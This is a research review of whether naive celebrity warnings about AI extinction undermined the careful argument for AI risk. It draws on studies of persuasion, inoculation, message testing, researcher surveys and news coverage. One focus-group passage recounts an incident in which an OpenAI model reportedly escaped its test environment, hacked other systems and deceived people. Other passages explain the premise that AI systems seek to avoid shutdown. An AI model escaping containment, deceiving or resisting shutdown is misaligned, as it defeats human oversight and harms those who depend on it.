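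Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, found dilution in real public campaigns. They showed 34 smokers either ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or only the two strongest of the ten. On a seven-point scale, inclination to quit averaged 5.36 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. Among 107 students, intention to vote was stronger after the three best reasons from a Nevada election office (6.25) than after the office's full list of ten (5.54). A third experiment, on exercise, found the same pattern only among people who enjoy thinking hard. Advocates don't seem to expect this. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people to choose an anti-smoking campaign, 88% chose the list of ten.

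These results don't fit Obermaier and Koch's explanation well. Participants rated the eight weaker reasons to quit smoking at 5.79 out of 7 for seriousness, which is far from clearly weak, so by that explanation the reasons should have helped. But the samples were small, and the lists also differed in length, which can have its own effects. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that a speaker who gives many arguments seems more expert but also more intent on persuading. Length can't explain the contrast in Obermaier and Koch's Study 3, though, because both longer texts contained four arguments.

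How much readers care about the issue may also matter. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for a new compulsory exam. One specious argument was that examining only graduate students was like racial discrimination. Students who thought the exam might begin the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive. Those who thought it was ten years away were more persuaded by the nine specious ones, apparently because there were more of them.

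Friedrich et al. (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, put strong and weak arguments for an exam into the same message, and varied the number of each and how much the exam mattered to the reader. Two leading theories of persuasion imply that weak arguments could suppress the effect of strong ones for readers with a stake in the outcome, and the results supported this. Participants also listed their thoughts as they read, and these lists suggested that weak arguments prompted unfavourable thoughts, which readers combined with their favourable ones.

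For most of the public in 2014, superintelligence was even more remote than an exam ten years away. If the pattern carries over, a series of famous names may have impressed them however good or bad the arguments were, while weak arguments would have hurt the case among AI researchers, who had a stake in the subject. Obermaier and Koch, however, suspect that involvement can have the opposite effect, because people who care about an issue may find weak arguments for it fairly strong. Their studies used unfamiliar local projects and can't settle this.

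The preprint *When Less is More* comes closest to this report's subject because its topics include AI regulation as well as legal reasoning. Its first study found signs that adding a weak argument reduced persuasion, but the second failed to replicate this. In the third, a weak argument made the overall case less persuasive when it went against the reader's initial position. Someone who already thought AI was harmless and then heard a naive warning would fit that condition. But these mixed results are too weak a basis for assuming that dilution happens reliably in arguments about AI.

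### What weak arguments do to supporters

A weak argument can also make people who already agree with its conclusion want to offer a better argument. Before the 2012 presidential election, Omair Akhtar, David Paunesku and Zakary Tormala, then at Stanford, asked 165 Americans how they felt about Barack Obama's bid for re-election. They then showed the participants arguments for Obama supposedly written by other voters. The strong arguments praised his record in difficult circumstances. One weak argument, reprinted in Scientific American's *Winning Hearts with Weak Arguments*, praised his wonderful family and his well-dressed wife.

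Obama's supporters were more willing to campaign for him after the weak arguments than after the strong ones. Having seen someone else argue poorly, they felt more capable of persuading others. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that later studies found this only among people who were unsure of themselves or of their views. In one, the effect appeared only when the researchers had told supporters they were average debaters. In another, uncertain opponents of a proposal for vegetarian school cafeterias wrote longer messages against it after reading weak arguments on their own side.

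Akhtar and colleagues did not find that weak arguments change minds, and argument strength made no difference to Obama's opponents. But their result complicates the second link in the claim under test, that weak statements crowded out better ones. A computer scientist who already worried about AI might have heard Musk's demon remark and decided to explain the problem properly. Experiments on voters can't show whether that happened. Because the studies compared weak arguments with strong ones, they also don't show that supporters do more after a weak argument than after none.

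### Inoculation

Dilution is about arguments that people meet together, while the inoculation effect is the finding that rejecting a weak argument can make people resist a stronger one later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He was interested in cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that nobody questions them, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People are surprisingly easy to argue out of a truism because they have never had to defend it. An inoculation makes them aware of arguments against their belief, then refutes some of those arguments.

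McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested how far the protection extends. In a two-hour session, 168 students at the University of Illinois read short essays about four health truisms and then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Some, for example, read a refutation of the claims that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. A later essay attacked the belief in check-ups, either by developing those two claims or by making two new ones, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and that people would put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment.

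| What the students read | Mean belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| An attack only | 9.94 |
| A refutation, then an attack using the same arguments | 12.16 |
| A refutation, then an attack using new arguments | 9.96 |
| A refutation and supporting arguments, then an attack using new arguments | 11.25 |

Refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had dealt with and none against new ones. Adding arguments in favour of the belief roughly halved how much an attack weakened it. The result in the fourth row doesn't hold in every study. McGuire mentions others in which refutation gave some protection against new arguments, though less than against the ones it had dealt with.

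With AI, the belief under attack is that machines will not destroy us. The rows with new arguments are relevant because the claim that machines will become malicious is different from the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown. Someone who has read a rebuttal of the first has no ready answer to the second, so on McGuire's figures they should be nearly as open to it as anyone else. The last row is more worrying for proponents of the serious argument. An article that ridicules evil robots and then gives readers positive reasons to expect AI to stay under control has the same form as the treatment in that row, and could make readers resistant to arguments it never mentions.

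Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated an earlier experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis with 679 students, using truisms about antibiotics and education. Two to seven days after an inoculation, the students read a strong attack on the belief. Inoculation protected the belief better than supporting arguments or no treatment did, mostly in line with the original result. Fransen and colleagues did not invite back students who scored below 10 out of 15 for belief in either truism, so the replication covers only people who were confident to begin with. The safety of machines may have been such a truism for people who had never thought about dangerous AI, though anyone who had seen *The Terminator* had at least met the opposite idea.

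There is less evidence about beliefs that people already dispute. Quereshi and Strauss (1980) reported an inoculating effect in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*. They considered it essential that participants actually defend their view, which is more like arguing with friends than reading a headline.

Most recent work uses inoculation against misinformation, often called "prebunking". Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell reliable items from unreliable ones and how ready they are to call anything unreliable, which a simple score would combine. Games and videos improved people's ability to tell the items apart but did not change their readiness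 to call items unreliable. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that such training can expand "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust", and treats the finding as a rebuttal of an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies.

This is mildly reassuring about AI, because it shows that people can learn to reject bad messages without becoming suspicious of good ones. But these games and videos were designed to teach people to tell the two apart, and Musk's tweet and the replies to it were not.

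### *The Cowpox of Doubt*

Scott Alexander applied inoculation to public debate in *The Cowpox of Doubt*, a Slate Star Codex post from April 2014, a few months before Musk's tweet. The post does not discuss AI, and its main example is homeopathy. Alexander fears that people who spend their time debunking homeopathy and moon-landing conspiracy theories come to think that false beliefs are always obvious, and so lose the ability to doubt their own. He illustrates the inoculation effect with a Christian who hears that Jesus is a copy of the god Mithras, learns from a history book that this is untrue, and becomes more sceptical of the next argument against Christianity.

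People who blame the famous warnings for the neglect of the careful argument can make their case with the example of the Christian, replacing Mithras with Musk's demon. The experiments partly support that case. Checking the history book serves the same purpose as McGuire's refutations, so it should protect the Christian against a more sophisticated version of the Mithras argument. But Alexander describes the effect as immunity to stronger arguments for the same conclusion, and McGuire found no such immunity when the arguments were new and refutation was the only defence.

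Research on how certain people are of their opinions also doesn't help Alexander's case. In several experiments, people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original view if they thought the message was strong, but their certainty didn't change if they thought it was weak. Their certainty also increased when they resisted an expert, but not when they resisted a non-expert. Someone who dismissed a car manufacturer's remark about demons should therefore have gained little confidence from doing so. Hawking may be an exception, if listeners took his fame as a physicist for expertise in AI.

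In the Mithras example, Alexander imagines the Christian concluding that atheists are "those people who think stupid things" and aren't worth taking seriously. Inoculation experiments don't capture this kind of judgement about a group, which could lead someone to dismiss arguments they have never heard. Weaver and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the effect of specious arguments, which may make their source seem unintelligent and cast doubt on everything else that source says. A listener who thought of Musk and Bostrom as members of one movement could reject *Superintelligence* on these grounds. This could plausibly explain how a weak warning might do lasting harm, but McGuire's results aren't evidence for it, because his students judged health claims and not the people who made them.

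### Different speakers, over years

In most of the dilution experiments, one source presents all the arguments in a single message, and participants give their opinion minutes later. The claim about AI concerns separate statements by an entrepreneur, a physicist and a philosopher, which people came across over several years. A bad argument casts doubt on the speaker's judgement more directly than on anyone else's.

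A weak argument may even help the next speaker. Stanford GSB (2008) summarises six studies by Tormala, Richard Petty and Joshua Clarkson in which people found a message more powerful when it followed one with less substance or from a less credible source. Someone who had just heard Musk on demons might therefore have found Bostrom more persuasive. But these were also short experiments, and in some the earlier message was on a different topic. When both speakers argue for the same conclusion, listeners have more reason to group them together, so it isn't clear whether the second speaker would still benefit.

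The time scales also differ. The longest interval in the replication by Fransen and colleagues was seven days. Resistance that fades within a month would not explain why someone ignored a book for years, although repeated rebuttals in the press might sustain that resistance.

The experiments also make everyone read the strong argument, so they measure how persuasive readers find it. The fourth link in the claim is that the careful argument went unexamined, which can happen because people never read it. To test that, researchers would have to show some people a naive warning from one speaker, wait several months, and then give everyone the option of reading a careful argument from another speaker. The number who chose to read it would matter more than how much it persuaded them.

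## Surveys and message tests on AI risk

Experiments on railway lines and toothbrushing show only indirectly how people respond to warnings about AI. A smaller body of research tests the warnings themselves, and one recent study measured how an audience responded to hearing the case at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, asking, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

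*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the event's audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

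| How much respondents had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Those who had heard only a little moved the most. For many people, "a little" means a headline, so if weak warnings had inoculated people against the careful argument, some of this group should have resisted it. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of the respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People put off by Musk's demon remark probably didn't attend. The study also had no control group, and the speaker was a co-author, so some of the rise could reflect the mood of the room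 or a wish to give the answer the organisers wanted. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

### Clips, articles and headlines

Most people have encountered AI risk in much shorter forms. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a test that used real media items, including a video of Musk called "I Tried To Warn You" and a CNN clip headlined "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race". The Observatory, which campaigns on existential risk, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults in December 2022. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% before seeing an item and 20.3% afterwards. They also listed the three most likely causes of extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

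On average, people became more worried after seeing these warnings, at least for the next few minutes. But the study is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it had no control group. Its count of people who raised their estimate of the probability of extinction also could not reveal a backfire, because the researchers recorded anyone who lowered their estimate as showing "no effect". The Hawking clip did especially well, but it contained more than Hawking's warning. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory post attributed its effect to James Barrat, an author who speaks in the clip.

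In an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or, as a control, nothing. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the risk the highest rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. But its readers also found it less credible, which reduced its effect. There was only one article for each tone, so something besides tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

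*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

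Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The effects are small, but they come from random assignment and large samples. They count against the weak evidence effect's prediction that short warnings generally lower belief in what they warn of. They don't rule out that especially poor warnings lower belief, because Hoes and Gilardi did not compare naive headlines with careful ones.

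Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as critics of the existential risk argument often say. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the same worry about stories of superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of distraction. In every group, participants rated AI as more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The result closest to distraction came from the second study, where extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple tests). The third study was larger and found no such drop. In the first study, extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms.

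People can worry about two things at once, but front pages and research budgets have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reviewed evidence on public and policy attention and found the distraction claim largely unsupported there too. But this research tests the critics' complaint that extinction displaces other subjects, so it doesn't settle the second link in the claim under test, that weak statements about extinction crowded out better arguments for taking it seriously.

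### Extinction against other themes

People who want the public to act on AI have also compared extinction with other reasons for concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October of that year, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs came first, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

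This method only ranks messages against one another. Respondents had to reject something in every set, so a message could finish last and still persuade people. The ranking also depends on just three sentences per theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it dragged down the average for its theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. These explanations come from other research, and the message test did not measure them. If they are correct, the careful argument would have struggled with the public even if Hawking and Musk had never mentioned AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned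 about losing control of AI, and surveys in which the public ranks AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Many people seem to accept the danger without giving it much priority.

Behaviour may follow the same pattern, although the evidence is thin. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a London protest in February 2026 with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. The protest, the largest that the campaign group PauseAI had held, drew about 300 people, while the petition drew more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

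Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most recent tests, in which focus groups in July and August 2026 turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect".

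The July script relied on the word of famous people, while the August script described an event that listeners could judge for themselves. The contrast suggests that famous names are a poor substitute for evidence, especially with listeners who distrust the people named. It does not show that famous names do harm, because no group heard the July script with only the names removed. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. The summary gives no group sizes and names no sponsor, so it is hard to know how much to trust the result. Participants were also unimpressed by a script for the opposite side. Many did not believe its promises about health, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem.

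### Who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the messenger affects how people respond to a warning about extinction from AI. Such an experiment would give several groups the same warning and change only whether it was attributed to a scientist, a chief executive, a celebrity or a former employee of an AI company. The nearest equivalent tested a message about AI's effect on the environment and found little difference between attributing it to a scientist and to a journalist. This is weak evidence about warnings from Musk or Hawking, who are far better known than the scientist or the journalist.

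Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested seven media items on 350 Americans in April 2023, with each person seeing one item. Items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, which over 80% of their audiences trusted to some degree, tended to have more effect than two from Fox News, which averaged about 58%. But every outlet ran a different piece, so the difference could come from the arguments. Of the two Time articles, Yudkowsky's raised the mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, and Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4. Trust in Time can't explain that gap, which might be due to the authors' names, the texts, or chance in groups of only 50.

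Polls show whom people say they trust, but not whose warnings would change their minds. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, while 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34% trusted them "not at all". The 54% combines two answers and the 13% counts only one, so the gap between them exaggerates the difference, although scientists are probably trusted more. In a five-country survey cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people said AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do.

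Trust in scientists also depends on politics. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, found that AI is not a polarised issue but that partisans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Given this and the Engagious results, any one messenger is unlikely to work equally well for everyone. It is also unclear how distrust would affect a chief executive's warning. Listeners might believe it because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or dismiss it as a way to advertise the product's power.

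Researchers have also studied the reasons people give for rejecting a warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities asked Americans to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the objections of the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

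| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, often because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The themes don't include distrust of the people giving the warning, which is some evidence against the third link, that audiences judged the case by its famous spokesmen. The evidence is limited because the sentence mentions no speaker for respondents to object to, and people don't always know what shaped their opinions.

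The less common reasons reveal more about what people had heard. One person wrote that AI seems unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. Another asked why someone could not just shut the computer off. The careful argument addresses both objections with its premise that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. These respondents either had not heard this premise or were not persuaded by it. Their comments are consistent with the idea that the careful argument did not reach much of the public, but they are not evidence that Musk or Hawking was the cause.

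### What AI researchers know about the argument

AI researchers are better placed than the public to examine the careful argument, so it matters more whether they ignored it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, compared with about 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and do not represent the field.

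A survey question that allows only one answer shows what people worry about most, but not how strong their other worries are. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could still be more worried about misinformation. Kestin and Soares report that when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. But only about 5% of the people they invited to their own survey completed it.

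Some researchers evidently associate the concern with films. One told O'Donovan and colleagues that the worry was how people use much less intelligent AI, not a rogue superintelligence like the murderous computers HAL 9000 in *2001* and Skynet in *The Terminator*. Another complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Both were rejecting the idea that AI would be malicious, which careful proponents of the concern also reject. They had evidently encountered the naive version of the argument, but they mentioned films rather than Musk or Hawking.

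In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the careful argument. Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. For comparison, Field also asked about ordinary machine learning concepts.

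| Concept | Experts who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

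Only 21% of the sample knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Most of the careful argument depends on this idea, so the figure supports the claim that many experts had never examined the argument. But people can know the idea without knowing the term, and 51% of the sample agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

People less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

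A small group of specialists could produce most of it. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that the risks are overstated, and the academics averaged 3.27. Suppose the safety researchers scored 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.35 across the whole sample. These familiarity scores are assumptions, chosen to fit the published percentages. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within either group, the gap between the groups would give a correlation of about

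−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.21

Here 2.4 is the gap in familiarity, 1.7 is the approximate gap in opinion, and 1.19 is the standard deviation of opinion in Field's data. The result is nearly all of the observed correlation. The correlation would then mean little more than that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

Even a real connection among ordinary researchers would not show whether learning the argument makes people worry or people who already worry go and read about it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and that people may be unfamiliar with the concern partly because public discussion often presents "cartoonish versions" of it, such as the Terminator. The second suggestion is very close to the claim under test, but the survey provides no evidence for it, because it did not ask participants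 what they had heard from famous people, whether it had put them off, or why they had not read further.

A more ordinary explanation is that researchers specialise and miss a lot of what happens outside their own area. More than 40% of the same experts knew little or nothing about Markov random fields or empirical risk minimisation, and celebrity warnings can't explain that. The style of the writing may also have put them off. Field cites interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, who found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical writing. Krueger similarly remembers colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy".

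If unfamiliarity with the argument were the main obstacle, reading it should help. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their beliefs about the risk. Only 87 people reached this stage, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts also differed in both author and argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Russell's reputation from that of his reasoning.

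## Which statements reach the public

Field's participants read Russell or Aschenbrenner because a researcher gave them the text. Outside an experiment, journalists and social media users choose which remarks about AI to pass on, and critics then choose which of those to answer. If both groups tend to pick weak statements, the public can get a poor impression of the case for AI risk even when most of the people making it argue well. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because the statements people see are not a fair sample of those made.

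The effects of the two rounds multiply. Suppose 30 of every 100 public statements about the danger are naive and 70 are careful, so the odds that a statement is naive are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If news outlets are four times as likely to report a naive statement as a careful one, the odds rise to 1.71, and 63% of reported statements are naive. If critics are then three times as likely to answer a naive statement, the odds rise to 5.14, and 84% of the statements they answer are naive. If only the critics were selective, the figure would be 56%. Someone who knew the subject only through the critics would think that people who warn of the danger nearly always argue badly. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the first round.

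### Who gets quoted

In 2018, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Musk. The 12% includes any reference to Musk, who also ran a car company that was promoting self-driving, so the share of articles that carried his warnings was probably smaller.

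Academics received less coverage than industry, and a few academics received most of their share. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* reports a search of 114 British and American outlets, up to September 2019, for the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in each country. The ten most mentioned received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half had none. Press mentions had a strong relationship with ties to industry, but no detectable relationship with how often other researchers cited a specialist's work.

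Interviews with British technology journalists suggest why the press keeps quoting the same people. Finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quote, so reporters go back to people who speak well and answer quickly. Some also admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance leads to more. These habits favour people who are easy to quote, whether or not they argue well. They favour naive statements only because the careful argument is harder to quote. It has four premises, and in 2014 tweets were limited to 140 characters. Still, two of the twelve most mentioned specialists were philosophers, so the press did not ignore people trained in careful argument.

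The famous voices on AI are now company heads. Carma, a media-measurement firm, analyzed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 major outlets in 37 markets. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk 27%, while Amodei, who talks about risk more than most chief executives, received 4%. The New Protagonist Network's study of the New York Times, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, also found that the newspaper covered Musk and Altman especially often.

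The famous warnings seem to have drawn more attention to existential risk from AI on social media. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. It attributes the change to experts' public statements, since no AI disaster had occurred. Musk's demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview both fall in that quarter, but Bostrom's book had come out a few months earlier, so the timing can't separate its influence from theirs. If few people on Twitter were discussing existential risk from AI before then, though, the soundbites had little discussion there to displace.

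### How much of the news is about extinction

Complaints about alarmist coverage are nearly as old as the warnings. Krakovna (2015) wrote in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that the media "relentlessly" focused on the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Gates. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists in industry complain privately about coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that puts claims about extinction first and diverts attention from present problems.

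Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2018 British study, concludes that such articles exist but are not typical. He cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) describes two studies that also found mostly positive coverage. One covered 1956 to 2018. The other covered 30 years of the New York Times and found optimism throughout, but growing concern in recent years about loss of control.

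Most of that research predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (both Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms that articles reported.

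| Study | Articles and period | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 popular free news sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | Software labelled 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI; two people coded 400 sentences about danger | Language of danger in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% after |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 in English, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, tested against 1,060 harms coded by hand | Existential risk in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported harms |
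| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 in English, same period | GPT-4o, tested against 300 harms coded by hand | AI safety, failures and limitations in 20.0% of American articles that reported harms |

The 7.24% is a share of the articles that reported some harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. By comparison, half of the articles that reported harms covered "societal risks", such as lost jobs and election misinformation. GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-coded harms into a plainly wrong category, but the errors would have to be far larger than that to make extinction a leading theme. The 20.0% in the last row is higher because its category also includes unreliable systems and weak safeguards. The two samples come from the same database and period, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

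A more serious problem is that paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from getting most of the articles they had selected. Research on paywalled newspapers suggests that the missing articles did not contain much alarm. *Disappointment or hype* (2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed societal and economic impacts.

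So extinction takes up much less of the news than the complaints suggest. But coverage contained more alarm after ChatGPT's release, and some of it was vague. Two people coded sentences about danger for Ryazanov and colleagues, and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase concerned specific abuses such as fraud. The share about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one person's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These last figures are the closest the research comes to a count of naive statements, but they probably overstate the problem, because a vague sentence in an article may come just before one that explains it.

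The share of articles on a topic also doesn't measure how much attention the topic gets. One front-page story about Hawking can reach more people than a hundred reports on new software. Mostly positive coverage can still exaggerate public anxiety. Carma rated 57% of the 2025 coverage as positive, yet found that the media overstated the intensity of that anxiety in more than half of the countries it studied.

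None of these studies tested the second link in the claim, that weak statements crowded out better ones. To test it, researchers would have to count the articles that explain why a machine's goals could lead it to do harm, and check whether that number fell when famous people gave short warnings. The studies' figures do show that the space for AI in the news can grow. In the sample collected by Ryazanov and colleagues, the average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, which left room for more of every kind of statement.

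### Straw men and weak men

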